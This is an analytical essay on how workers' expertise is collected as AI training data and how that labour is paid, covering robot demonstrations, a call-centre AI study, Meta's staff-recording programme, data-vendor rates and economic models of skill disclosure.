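Remote control gives cleaner data, because the recording contains the exact movements of the robot's joints. Tony Zhao and colleagues built a cheap remote-control system for *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (2023). A person moves one pair of mechanical arms, and a second pair copies the motion while cameras record. With about ten minutes of demonstrations per task, the robot learned jobs such as slotting a battery into a remote control, and succeeded 80 to 90 percent of the time. The researchers reduced drift by having the model plan a long sequence of movements at once. If it plans 100 at a time, a task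 of 1,000 movements takes ten decisions, which leaves fewer chances to drift.

First-person video is much cheaper to collect, since the worker needs only a camera on the head or chest and can carry on with the job. But it doesn't record how hard the worker grips, and a robot's hand differs from a human one, so developers have to infer the matching robot movements. In November 2025 the start-up Build AI released 10,000 hours of such video from more than 2,000 factory workers. Its description of the data didn't include how much the workers received.

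Where companies hire people specifically to be recorded, pay varies widely by country. In 2024, Tesla advertised for people to wear a motion-capture suit and walk for more than seven hours a day to train its humanoid robot, at $25 to $48 an hour. In southern India, where wages are a small fraction of Tesla's rate, the data company Objectways has employed people to fold towels repeatedly with cameras strapped to their foreheads. Towel folding takes little specialised skill, so buyers can go wherever labour is cheapest, but they have fewer places to find experienced machinists or electricians to film.

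Households can end up paying to be recorded. In October 2025, the robotics company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 home robot and said its own staff would operate the machine remotely for chores it had not yet learned. This gives 1X demonstrations of chores in customers' homes. A cleaner who used to do those chores would have no part in the arrangement.

### Call centres

The best evidence of what recorded work is worth comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied a business software company that had introduced an AI assistant. Its support agents, most of them in the Philippines, solved customers' technical problems by text chat.

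The assistant ran on a language model from OpenAI's GPT-3 family. The assistant's maker trained the model further on the company's old chats, labelled by whether the agent had solved the problem, how long it took and whether the agent was a top performer, so the system could favour what successful agents tended to write. During a live chat it suggested replies and relevant technical documents, which the agent could use, edit or ignore.

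The company introduced the tool gradually, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with similar agents who were still waiting. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the rollout covered more than 5,000 support workers and that the number of problems solved per hour rose by 15 percent on average. Less skilled and less experienced agents gained about 30 percent. The most skilled and experienced agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell a little. New agents who had used the tool for two months did as well as agents who had worked there for more than six months without it.

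Several findings suggest that agents were learning top agents' methods from the assistant, not just saving typing. Weaker agents' messages came to resemble those of stronger agents. Agents who followed the suggestions more closely improved more. When the software went down, agents who had been using it still worked faster than they had before they got it.

The top agents provided the most valuable chats and gained least from the result. The study reports no payment to them for the chats, and it raises the question of whether workers should be compensated for such data. In a call centre that pays bonuses by rank, a top agent could lose money as other agents catch up.

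A 15 percent productivity gain doesn't have to eliminate any jobs, but if customer demand stays the same, 870 agents can do the work that 1,000 did before. The study measured output at one company with a model that is now very old, so it doesn't show how many agents the whole industry will need.

#### Employment since the chatbots arrived

Call-centre employment worldwide peaked in December 2023 and has since fallen 5.3 percent, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026. Of 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the last eight showed a fall from a year earlier, and the latest fall was the steepest. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots.

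Revelio Labs also compared call centre work in middle-income countries with other office work there. The two grew together until ChatGPT appeared. Call centre work then stalled or shrank, while other office work kept growing. A general slump in office hiring is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the cause could still be something specific to call centres, such as better websites that give customers fewer reasons to call.

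Most former call-centre agents don't move into better-paid jobs. Of those in middle-income countries who changed jobs, 10.8 percent went into technical support, customer success or software and data, where median pay was 7 to 13 percent higher. Half took other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for lower pay.

The Philippine contact-centre association reports the opposite trend. It counted 1.68 million full-time workers in 2025, up from 1.62 million, and forecast 1.73 million for 2026 (Ayeng 2026, *AI remains helpful to contact centers*). Its president said this growth countered the common notion that AI displaces workers. American companies were also still hiring offshore (Rogelberg 2026, *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*).

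Both sets of figures can be right. Philippine centres can grow by taking work from more expensive countries even as the worldwide total falls. The association also counts back-office services such as accounting and human resources, and its latest full year is 2025, while Revelio's data runs into 2026. Revelio estimates headcounts largely from online professional profiles, so it may miss agents without one. The association has an interest in reassuring its members and attracting clients, so its forecasts deserve more caution than its counts.

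Even in the Philippines, each worker seems to be handling more business. Revenue rose 6.9 percent in 2025 and employment about 4 percent, so revenue per worker rose roughly 3 percent, although higher prices could account for some of that. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) described rising export revenue alongside slowing job growth. The wider outsourcing industry once aimed to employ 2.5 million workers by 2028, but its best case is now 2.14 million.

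J.C. Punongbayan, an economist at the University of the Philippines, argues in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) that the lower target looks partly like a correction of an over-ambitious one. He adds that a growing headcount can hide lost jobs, because a firm may cut some positions while adding others and might have hired more people without AI. American proposals to discourage offshoring are another complication, since clients may put off expanding in the Philippines before any new rule takes effect.

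The number of customer service representatives in the United States fell 3.7 percent, from 2,859,000 in 2023 to 2,753,000, according to official figures quoted by Contact Center Pipeline (2026). The magazine puts annual staff turnover at American contact centres at 30 to 45 percent. With so many people leaving, employers could make a cut of that size without dismissing anybody, by hiring fewer replacements. The people who lose out would then mostly be applicants, who never worked there and so produced none of the training data.

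### Offices

In April 2026, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, became the first large employer known to record its own staff's screens and keystrokes to train AI agents. Its programme, the Model Capability Initiative, used software on American employees' work computers to capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots in a designated list of apps and websites (Fortune, 2026, citing Reuters).

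Meta's stated purpose was to teach models the basics of using a computer. It told staff that models were good at research and coding but poor at simple tasks such as choosing from a dropdown menu or using keyboard shortcuts. In a leaked recording quoted in the WIRED article *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg described the aim more broadly: "AI models learn from watching really smart people do things". By his account, the recordings of staff were also supposed to capture some of their judgement.

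Casey Newton obtained screenshots of Meta's internal discussion for his Platformer article *The week that Meta employees became training data*. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, had described a future in which agents "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review them. When an employee asked how to opt out, Bosworth answered that "there is no opt out on your work provided laptop." The list of recorded sites included Gmail, and he suggested that anyone worried about that avoid checking personal email at work. Meta said it would not use the data in performance reviews. It excluded its European staff, which Platformer attributed to privacy law and worker protections in Europe.

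#### The layoffs and the petition

In the same week, Meta confirmed that it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce, and leave 6,000 open positions unfilled. Employees connected the two announcements. Meta cannot have used the recordings to train replacements for those 8,000 people, because it had barely started collecting them. But employees had good reason to suspect that Meta wanted smaller teams. It had considered shrinking many teams by 60 percent on the assumption that AI would let them work as well as before, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*. Reuters reported that on 19 May, the night before the first round of cuts, Zuckerberg called off planning for a second.

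Meta staff petitioned the company to stop collecting computer-use data from employees, contract workers and interns for AI training. reasonableklout posted the petition to Hacker News as *Petition against Meta's employee training data collection for ML models*. The petitioners objected mainly on grounds of privacy and consent. They expected the software to pick up health records and social security numbers, and said that Meta had let some executives opt out. They did not ask for payment. Some employees feared that the data would help Meta replace them, but privacy was probably easier to unite behind, and California law already gives workers rights over their personal data.

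The Next Web (2026) reported in May that the campaign also used flyers and that British staff had begun a union drive. By early June, the petition had more than 1,500 signatures. The organisers wanted the whole programme scrapped. Meta then let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or apply for an exemption, according to *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026). *Meta is scaling back its employee keystroke-tracking program after worker backlash* (Tolomia, 2026) added that some workers would be able to opt out altogether.

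Later in June, a Meta engineer warned that anyone inside the company could access databases of the recorded material. Employees filled internal forums with complaints, and Meta paused the programme because of the security failure, as WIRED reported in *Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program Following Internal Data Leak*. The company said it had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the data.

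The programme was still suspended in September, and by then the petition had more than 1,800 signatures, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). That is just over 2 percent of the 78,865 people Meta employed before the layoffs. Meta indicated that participation would be optional if the programme came back, but it has not said whether the recordings trained any model. The protest won the limited opt-outs, but the full suspension came only after the exposure, so it is hard to know what the protest alone would have achieved.

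Meta also ordered employees to make training data. It moved about 6,500 engineers and product managers into a new unit to write coding puzzles and other problems that its models could not solve, and told them to join or leave the company. Employees called it "the draft". Six weeks later, Meta made the work voluntary, according to The State of AI, citing Business Insider. The data was commissioned in the sense that employees produced it on purpose, but they received their normal salaries and, at first, would have lost their jobs by refusing. A Mercor contractor who turns down the same kind of task loses a few hours' pay.

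### What stays behind when a worker leaves

Employers can collect workers' expertise without recording their screens, because workers now teach AI assistants by using them. After an accountant has corrected an assistant's tax memos for a few months, it will draft them her way. If she changes jobs, the assistant stays with the company. Ekelhart and colleagues call this process expertise capture. They argue that the problem is more fundamental than surveillance and continues when monitoring stops.

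Their paper distinguishes two places where a worker's contribution can end up. One is the material that a company's software gives the model each time it runs, such as saved prompts, example answers, notes from past sessions and searchable documents. People can often read these items and delete them one at a time. The other is the model's parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. After training, nobody can identify which of those numbers came from a particular accountant's work.

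Ekelhart and colleagues follow a single correction from a support worker to the company's next AI assistant. The current assistant drafts an unsuitable reply to a customer in financial difficulty, and the worker replaces it with an approved hardship exception. The system logs both versions. A quality team then approves the worker's reply as an example answer, and the software stores it so that the assistant can look it up in similar cases. The two versions also form a preference comparison, which the company can use to train an adapter, a small set of extra parameters attached to a model. The company then builds the adapter into its next assistant.

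A worker's correction becomes harder to trace and remove at each stage. While it is only a log entry, the company can find and delete it. Once it has been used with thousands of others to train an adapter, the company can delete the whole adapter but not one worker's contribution. Methods for removing the influence of particular data from a model can damage its other abilities, and it is hard to check whether they worked. If a company trains a model on its logs in the second week, erasing the logs after 90 days doesn't undo the training.

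The paper proposes three remedies, which are much easier to build in at the start than to add later:

- The system records who contributed each item, for what purpose, how confidential it is and which later models used it.
- It stores general lessons separately from the cases they came from, so that a departing worker could take a rule of thumb and leave the client's name behind.
- When someone leaves, the company lists everything that person contributed, exports or deletes what it can, and notes what it cannot remove.

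No one yet knows whether software can reliably separate a lesson from the case it came from. A banker's rule about when to distrust a forecast may make little sense without the deal she learned it from. The employer also has a legitimate claim to the result, because it paid for the work, supplied the clients and has to protect their secrets. The paper doesn't try to settle who should own the result. It also doesn't measure how often companies turn corrections into training data, so its support example shows that current technology allows this, not that employers typically do it.

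European data law gives workers limited help. Their right to transfer personal data covers what they provided, but not what a system inferred from it. The EU's AI Act requires record-keeping only for high-risk systems, and those records don't have to show what each worker contributed.

Ekelhart and colleagues, citing research by Zoë Cullen, Danielle Li and Shengwu Li, write that workers begin to withhold what they know when they expect an employer to use their contributions against them. To withhold her best phrases, a support agent might have to give up her AI assistant. She would then lose its help while her manager compared her with colleagues who still had it. Based on the call-centre results, a novice would probably lose far more than a top agent, whose phrases are the most worth copying.

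## How the hourly price is set

Employers who record their workers rarely pay them separately for the data, but experts who make commissioned data are paid for it, usually by the hour. In late 2026, vendors were offering American professionals about $24 to $400 an hour. Even the top rate looks small compared with what a model that does part of a profession's work might be worth. This is partly because the developer keeps much less of that value than it first appears, and partly because most experts compete with people who could supply much the same data.

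### Advertised rates

The broadest figures come from a job board that reads the data vendors' vacancy pages every hour. On 4 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* counted 3,988 open roles that stated an hourly rate. For law, medicine and finance jobs open to US residents, the median advertised rate ranged from $24 an hour at Volga Partners to $300 at Surge AI. Rates also differed widely within each field:

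| Field | Highest vendor median | Lowest vendor median | Vendors compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) | 15 |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) | 17 |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | 11 |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | 18 |

The figures for separate fields appear to include jobs in any country, so part of each gap reflects where a vendor recruits. Americans could apply for all of the jobs in the $24 to $300 range, so that gap instead reflects differences in occupation and task. The category includes both surgeons and bookkeepers, and some vendors want simple checks while others want problems that the best models can't solve.

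All of these are counts of advertisements. They don't show how many people a vendor hired at the stated rate or how many hours those people worked. A vendor may also leave an attractive advertisement up to collect applicants for later.

Most offers pay far less than the ones that make headlines. On 5 December, the front page of AITraining.jobs, *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, gave a median of $50 an hour across all kinds of work, with a typical range of $35 to $150. The site put the median for law, medicine and finance together at $80. Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary*, a guide for applicants, gives an average of about $31 and a range from $12 to more than $200.

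The hourly rates that make headlines are real offers, but they are for people with unusual qualifications. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, lists $400 for a civil rights attorney, $170 for a specialist in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for a software engineer. According to the recruiting company Pin, Surge AI has paid venture capitalists and heads of start-ups $500 to $1,000 an hour to evaluate business strategy.

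### From the advertised rate to actual earnings

Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That comes to about $133 each. Pay for a normal day's work is likely higher, because the 30,000 includes everyone who works at some point in a given week, and many of them are probably not working on any one day. Over seven days the average is about $933, which a contractor would earn in less than 12 hours at $80 an hour or about 30 hours at $31.

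An average also doesn't show how unequal the payments are. If 1,000 of the contractors earned $2,000 a day, the other 29,000 would average $69. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) mentions a radiologist who earned about as much in an hour as another contractor did in a week.

The contractor count may also be out of date. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* gave the same figure of 30,000 in February, when Mercor was paying out roughly $2 million a day. Either average earnings doubled in six months, or the workforce grew and the company kept quoting the old number. The second seems more likely, which would put the true average below $133.

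#### Hours that never arrive

Hourly pay protects experts when a task takes longer than expected, but it doesn't guarantee them any hours. In *I Work in Hollywood*, a television writer describes joining a project that was meant to provide 20 hours a week for two months. She got 10 hours a week for two weeks, about an eighth of the total she had expected, before the project ended one morning without notice.

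Katya, the former content marketer in Dzieza's feature, first saw Mercor in an advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour or more. According to 凤凰网, she found the automated interview suspicious and closed the page, but applied a few weeks later after receiving an invitation. The project she joined lasted only days. Mercor's next offer included an introductory video call on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she signed the contract. She accepted and worked until she had to sleep.

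#### Flat fees and unpaid time

Some projects pay a flat fee for each task, so workers earn less per hour when a task takes longer. Those who hurry to protect their earnings may produce worse data. Other projects pay only when a reviewer approves the result, so a rejected task can mean several hours of unpaid work. Workers may also have to read long instructions, pass a test or wait for tasks to appear, all without pay.

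Actual hourly earnings under these terms are

E = a × F / (t + u)

where F is the fee, a the share of tasks that reviewers approve, t the time spent on the task and u the unpaid time that goes with it. Take an invented task that pays $150 and takes two hours. The vendor could honestly advertise it at $75 an hour. If reviewers approve 80 percent of the worker's tasks and each one involves an extra hour of reading and waiting, the worker earns $40 an hour.

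In a survey published in 2018, the International Labour Organization measured the unpaid time of 3,500 online data workers in 75 countries. They earned an average of $4.43 per hour of paid work, but for each paid hour they spent another 20 minutes on unpaid work, such as looking for tasks and taking tests. Including that time reduced their average to $3.29. Most were doing simple online tasks, so the survey is weak evidence about lawyers and doctors, who may spend less time searching for tasks and more time reading instructions.

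Pay at the bottom of the market can be even lower. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) reports an average of about $1.22 an hour and that three-quarters of the Egyptian data workers it surveyed depend on this income to pay their bills. It describes their rates as frozen since the 2018 survey. But the $4.43 it uses for comparison is an average for workers in many countries, so comparing the two figures doesn't show how Egyptian pay has changed.

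Whether a vendor must pay for training and waiting depends partly on the worker's legal status. American employers generally have to pay employees for compulsory training, while contractors get whatever their contracts provide. Moneywise reports open legal cases over whether Mercor controls its contractors as an employer would. If the workers win, an hour of data work could cost more even if the advertised rate stays the same.

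### Are rates rising or falling?

The clearest change in pay for similar work was a cut from $21 to $16 an hour, or 24 percent. Futurism reported that in late 2025 Mercor suddenly closed Musen, a project for Meta that had employed about 5,000 data labellers at its peak, and offered the labellers places on another project at the lower rate. Mercor said the new project would offer steadier work and let people work more hours, so a labeller who had been short of tasks might not have lost income overall.

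The evidence for specialists is harder to interpret. Pin's guide, which draws on 2025 sources, put Mercor's rates at $110 to $130 an hour for lawyers and $130 to $170 for primary care physicians. The $400 advertisement from October 2026 doesn't show that legal rates have tripled, because it gives the top rate for one speciality, while the guide gives one vendor's usual range. The vendors' medians for law in December ran from $20 to $141, so Mercor's earlier range for lawyers would still be near the top of the market.

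Job boards don't settle whether pay has risen or fallen either. In March 2026, aigigjobs (2026) found that hourly roles on ten platforms advertised an average of $50 at the top of their pay ranges. The December median on AITraining.jobs was also $50, but it covered all the rates on 49 platforms. Because the two figures measure different things, pay could have risen or fallen a good deal between those months even though the figures match.

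Even a reliable average for the whole market could mislead, because buyers have been moving from generalists to specialists. Suppose half of all hours go to generalists at $20 and half to specialists at $100, for an average of $60. If both rates fall by 10 percent over the next year but specialists' share of hours rises to three-quarters, the average rises 20 percent to $72, even though both groups earn less per hour.

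The supply of workers is growing quickly. PYMNTS reports that data annotator ranks fourth among the fastest-growing American jobs on LinkedIn, and that experts now make up 30 percent of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work. Foody told the Advisor Perspectives columnist that Mercor planned to expand its contractor base "by many orders of magnitude". Specialists' rates may not fall, because demand has grown too, but a vendor with more applicants has less reason to raise them.

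### Data work compared with a main job

The most detailed publicly described pay records come from the vendor micro1. *The Benchmark Ceiling* uses them to compare what professionals in law, medicine, engineering and finance earned per hour on micro1's tasks with what they said they earned in their main jobs. Data work paid 15 to 25 percent more on average. The premium was 35 to 50 percent for the quarter of workers with the hardest tasks and scarcest credentials, and close to zero for people doing routine tasks.

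The researchers also sorted tasks into four groups by difficulty. After controlling for field, credentials and experience, they found that the premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest group than for the easiest. The difference remained large when they also controlled for the extra time that hard tasks take. The best-paid tasks in law involved interpreting statutes and analysing questions without a clear precedent, while those in medicine involved patients whose symptoms didn't fit the usual pattern. These tasks require a lot of tacit knowledge, so buyers cannot easily replace the expert with somebody following written instructions.

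This fits the idea that scarcity sets the price, but there are reasons to discount the size of the premium. One of the two researchers, Mark Esposito, is micro1's chief economist. The detailed wage study behind the figures was still in preparation when they published, so outsiders cannot check how they chose the workers or calculated the pay. The premium also depends on who accepts the work. A lawyer who earns $300 an hour will usually turn down an offer of $150 and so not appear in the records, while a lawyer who earns $100 may accept. Lawyers who take data work would therefore earn a premium even if the average lawyer would take a pay cut to do it.

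The comparison may also leave out benefits. American private employers spend roughly 40 cents on benefits and payroll taxes for every dollar of wages, so an employee on $100 an hour receives a package worth about $140, against $120 for a contractor with a 20 percent premium. This matters less to contractors who keep a main job and already have health insurance. For a professional who has lost that job, $120 an hour with no guaranteed hours is a much worse deal than it looks from the 20 percent premium. Some contractors still do very well. One told the Advisor Perspectives columnist that they would never earn this much again.

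### Why valuable data earns an ordinary wage

A developer can reuse a finished rubric without using it up. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026), a research agenda that first appeared in October 2025, uses the economists' term for this property and describes data as nonrival. But it adds that data can lose value through overuse, as when test questions leak into a model's training material, and that the same dataset is worth different amounts to different buyers, depending on what they already have.

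A buyer cannot judge the quality of finished data without looking at it, and a buyer who has looked at it can copy it. Paying an expert by the hour avoids this problem because the parties can agree on a rate before the data exists, but it ties the price to the expert's time. According to Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, buyers usually pay an hourly rate for the expert plus a charge for the vendor that organises the work and checks its quality.

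Owners of existing archives can often earn more because they license their material and keep ownership of it, whereas a property lawyer who signs over all rights to a rubric can't license it later. News Corp's deal with OpenAI is worth more than $250 million over five years, and Google pays Reddit about $60 million a year for its users' posts.

Licensing doesn't necessarily pay the people who did the work. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas examined 24 large deals and found that only seven paid the original creators. Some of the other 17 may also have paid creators, since the list marks several as partial or unclear and includes purchases of whole companies. Mercor counts as one of the seven because it pays experts by the hour. HarperCollins offered authors half of the $5,000 that Microsoft paid for each book. The French newspaper *Le Monde* gives its journalists a quarter of its AI licensing revenue,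 a share they won through their union.

#### The next qualified person

Suitable workers are often paid according to how many of them are available. If a developer needs 20 property lawyers and 200 suitable ones apply, some might work for $80 an hour while others want $300. If the vendor can find 20 who will accept $95, it can pass over those who hold out for $300 and has no reason to pay much more than $95, however valuable the finished model might be. If only 15 lawyers in the country qualify, the developer has to compete for them, and the price can rise towards what the data is worth. A $400 rate for civil rights attorneys probably means the buyer had trouble finding enough people with the right experience.

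The hourly price also depends on the value of the last hour a developer buys. The first hundred hours of advice on leases might correct serious errors in the model, while the two-thousandth hour might improve a few rare answers. The developer keeps buying until another hour is worth about what it costs, and it pays the same rate for the earlier, more valuable hours.

*No Last Mile* (Ansari, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) models how the hourly price is set across a whole economy. In the model, some people do ordinary work while others make expert data, which adds to a stock of AI capability. More capability makes ordinary work more productive, but each addition helps less than the one before. Workers can switch freely between the two kinds of work and move to whichever pays more, so in the long run both pay the same.

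Pay can still differ between tasks. The researchers write a worker's wage as w = p × a, where a is the worker's productivity at a given kind of task and p is what a unit of that work adds. As experts put more hours into one kind of task, p falls. Workers earn a premium for tasks that few people are qualified to do, while simple tasks pay close to what workers around the world could earn in other work. The micro1 records and the advertisements roughly fit this pattern.

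The title *No Last Mile* refers to the paper's prediction that demand for expert data never ends. Laws, software and professional standards change, so part of the capability goes out of date and people have to renew it. The long-run share of all labour that goes into data work is

s = γδ / (γδ + (1 − α)(r + δ))

where γ is the percentage by which output rises when capability rises by 1 percent, δ the share of capability that goes out of date each period, and r the interest rate. The term 1 − α measures how strongly output depends on ordinary labour. With invented values of 0.06 for γ, 0.2 for δ, 0.05 for r and two-thirds for 1 − α, the share is 6.7 percent. The researchers' own estimate is 5 to 7 percent.

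Data vendors would benefit greatly from an economy with one worker in 16 making expert data, and Ali Ansari, the lead author, runs one such vendor, micro1. The prediction depends on the assumption that only human labour can renew the capability. Automatic graders already do some of this work. If they took over most of it, capability could keep going out of date while the share of people in data work shrank towards zero.

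#### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer buys 2,000 hours of expert work at $150 an hour, for a total of $300,000. The data lets its model automate 1 percent of the work in a profession with a total wage bill of $50 billion, which saves $500 million a year. The experts receive less than a thousandth of one year's saving.

The developer has to share the saving with its customers, pay for computing power and cover the cost of its failures, so it could not necessarily have paid the workers a thousand times as much.

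| Adjustment | Invented assumption | Amount left |
|---|---|---|
| Wages saved | 1 percent of $50 billion | $500 million a year |
| Price to customers | They pay a fifth of what they save | $100 million a year |
| Computing power to run the model | It costs half of revenue | $50 million a year |
| Rival developers | They take three-quarters of the market | $12.5 million in the first year |
| Falling prices | Profit halves every year | $25 million in total |
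| Failed projects | One in ten succeeds | $2.5 million on average |
| Training and engineers | $1 million for each attempt | $1.5 million on average |

The $1.5 million left to pay for data comes to $750 for each hour of expert work, which is still five times what the experts earned but far below the original ratio. The vendor also takes a share. If two-thirds of the developer's payment reaches the experts, as at Mercor, the data costs the developer $450,000 and its expected profit is about $1 million.

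Small changes can turn the developer's average profit into a loss. If one project in 20 succeeded instead of one in ten, the developer would lose $200,000 on average. If it had no rivals, it would make four times as much from each success and could afford to pay far more. Customers gain most in the example because they keep $400 million of the first year's saving.

Even the $750 isn't the value of any one expert's hour. The project earns nothing if it lacks the data, the computing power or the engineers, so there is no single correct way to divide the profit among them. One lawyer's work may also overlap so much with other lawyers' work that the developer would lose little without it.

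### Charging for lost future income

An expert who expects the model to reduce her income later might ask for compensation in advance. Her lowest acceptable fee would then be

F = C + q × L

where C is what she would charge for her time alone, L the income she would lose if the model succeeded, in today's money, and q the amount by which her taking part raises the chance of that loss.

Suppose a worker is considering 100 hours of work producing training data. She would normally charge $15,000, and she stands to lose $500,000 if the automation succeeds. If she is the only person who can supply a missing skill, her participation might raise the chance of success by 30 percentage points. She should then ask for an extra $150,000, which brings her rate to $1,650 an hour. If thousands of others could supply the same data, her participation might raise the chance by only one in 10,000. The extra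 charge is then $50, or 50 cents an hour.

She loses $500,000 in both cases if the model succeeds. In the second case, though, refusing the job would hardly protect her, because the developer would hire somebody else. Her $50 also covers only her own expected loss. If 10,000 lawyers face the same threat, her work reduces their combined expected income by about $500,000, and nobody includes this loss in the price.

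Competition makes even the $50 hard to get. Some lawyers have little future income to protect because they have retired, are leaving the profession, or, like Katya, have already lost the job that the model is learning to do. They can accept a fee that covers only their time. Bianet describes a workforce that includes laid-off professionals and new graduates who cannot find work, which suggests that vendors have many such people to choose from. Their willingness to accept less therefore tends to set the price for experts who have more future income to lose.

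An expert has a better chance of charging for lost income if she has a rare skill and can afford to wait. She could also ask for a share of later revenue, so that neither side has to guess in advance whether the model will work. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas point out that nobody can feasibly trace a model's success to individual contributions when it has learned from millions of sources. But in a commissioned project, the vendor knows who worked on each task, so it could divide a fixed share of revenue by hours or approved tasks without measuring anyone's influence on the model.

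The harder problem is risk. In the worked example, a 5 percent share of the $25 million from a successful project would give the experts $1.25 million, about four times the $300,000 they would earn at the hourly rate. But only one project in ten succeeds, so the share is worth $125,000 on average, less than half the hourly pay. To match the hourly pay on average, they would have to negotiate a 12 percent share and be able to go without pay until the model sold, with a 90 percent chance of getting nothing.

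## Why showing a skill today can lower a worker's pay tomorrow

Workers who cannot charge for the future income they may lose can try to protect it by showing less of what they know. A support agent's best answers help her customers today, but if her employer trains an assistant on them, her manager will need her less next year. Whether she gains by leaving some of those answers unrecorded depends on how much the assistant would learn from them, how hard they are to hide, and what her colleagues do.

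*Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) formally models a worker's choice to show or withhold a skill. *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, from Harvard Business School AI Institute, summarises the paper's argument as saying that withholding makes sense for each worker but leaves everyone collectively worse off. The March 2026 revision keeps this argument. Danielle Li, who co-wrote the paper, also co-wrote the call-centre study in which an assistant learned from top agents' chats.

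### A wage for this year and a wage for next year

The model has one firm, several workers and two periods, such as this year and next. A worker's skill, θ, is the most she can produce in a period. In the first period, she chooses how much of her skill to reveal by using it where the firm can record it. The knowledge she reveals, k, is also her output, so a worker with a skill of 100 who reveals 60 produces 60.

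The firm then trains an AI system on everything its workers revealed. The system's quality, α(k), is how much the firm could produce in a worker's position without her, either with the AI alone or with a less skilled person using it. Quality is zero if nobody reveals anything, and it never falls when somebody reveals more.

In the second period the firm and the worker bargain again. If they fail to agree, she earns nothing and the firm makes do with α. If they agree, she produces the full θ, because there is no third period to worry about. An agreement is therefore worth θ − α more than no agreement. She gets a share γ of that gain, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures her bargaining strength. Her second wage is

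w₂ = γ × max(θ − α(k), 0)

The zero applies when the AI is at least as good as she is, because keeping her then adds nothing to share.

For example, a worker with a skill of 100 and a bargaining share of one half earns 50 in each period without AI. If the AI's quality is 0.6 times the highest skill level that any worker reveals, and she reveals all of her skill, the firm has an AI of quality 60. Her wage in the second period is then half of the 40-point gap between her skill and the AI's quality, or 20.

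She still produces 100 in the second period, and the AI produces nothing. The AI cuts her wage by 30 only because it improves the firm's outside option, which is what the firm gets if the two sides don't reach an agreement.

A novice with a skill of 50 in the same firm would be even worse off. The AI outperforms him, so his second wage is zero, while the firm's output from his position rises from 50 to 60. All the productivity gains in the model come from positions like his, because the firm gets either the worker's output or the AI's, whichever is larger. Cullen and colleagues assume that the firm keeps a worker when it is indifferent between keeping him and letting him go, so in the model he stays employed at no pay, though in practice he would leave.

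### When it pays to hide

Workers can hide their skills by leaving procedures undocumented, moving conversations to channels the firm doesn't record, disguising their prompts or doing part of the job out of sight. This takes effort. In the model, that effort is a cost, c(k), which is zero for a worker who reveals everything and never falls as she hides more. According to CIRHR's *Labor as Capital* (2026), the abstract of a talk Li gave at the University of Toronto, workers in the researchers' survey believed they had substantial flexibility in how much they shared.

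In the example, suppose hiding each unit takes effort equivalent to 0.2 in wages, and the worker can hide at most 40 units because she has to show the rest to do her job. Each hidden unit lowers the AI's quality by 0.6, which raises her second wage by 0.3, a gain of 0.1 after subtracting the effort. If she hides all 40, the AI's quality is 36 and her second wage is 32. Subtracting 8 for the effort leaves 24, which is 4 more than the 20 she gets by revealing everything. This calculation holds her first wage fixed.

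More generally, a lone worker gains from hiding if γ × β is greater than the cost of hiding one unit, where β is how much each unit she reveals improves the AI. A worker with little bargaining power therefore has less reason to hide. If her share γ were 0.3 instead of 0.5, each hidden unit would raise her wage by only 0.18, less than it costs to hide. The example weights the two periods equally, but in the full model she can care more or less about the second than the first.

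The firm would like to prohibit all this, but it can't specify in a contract what a worker must reveal. It might know that one of its negotiators closes more deals than anyone else without knowing which of her habits are responsible. Cullen and colleagues therefore assume that her pay cannot depend on how much knowledge she reveals. They also assume that neither side can commit this year to next year's wage. If the firm could guarantee her 50 next year however good the AI became, she would have nothing to gain from hiding her knowledge.

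Buyers of commissioned data can specify more of what they want than an employer can. An AI developer that orders a memo about a lease can reject one that overlooks an amendment. Workers therefore have less room to withhold their skills, but only the skills the buyer knows to ask for. A developer hires an experienced lawyer partly for the things it wouldn't have thought of, and she can leave those out and still produce an acceptable memo.

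### What a colleague reveals

Suppose the worker has a colleague with the same skill, and the AI is still as good as the better of their two records allows. If the colleague reveals 80, the AI's quality will be at least 48 whatever the worker does. She still gains by hiding skill until she reveals only 80, but hiding more takes effort without raising her wage. Her best choice is to reveal exactly as much as her colleague does, and the same is true for the colleague.

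Any level of disclosure from 60 to 100 is therefore an equilibrium if both workers choose it, meaning neither can do better by changing alone. Both would prefer 60, which leaves each with 24 after hiding costs, to 100, which leaves each with 20. But if one worker has revealed everything, hiding only wastes the other's effort.

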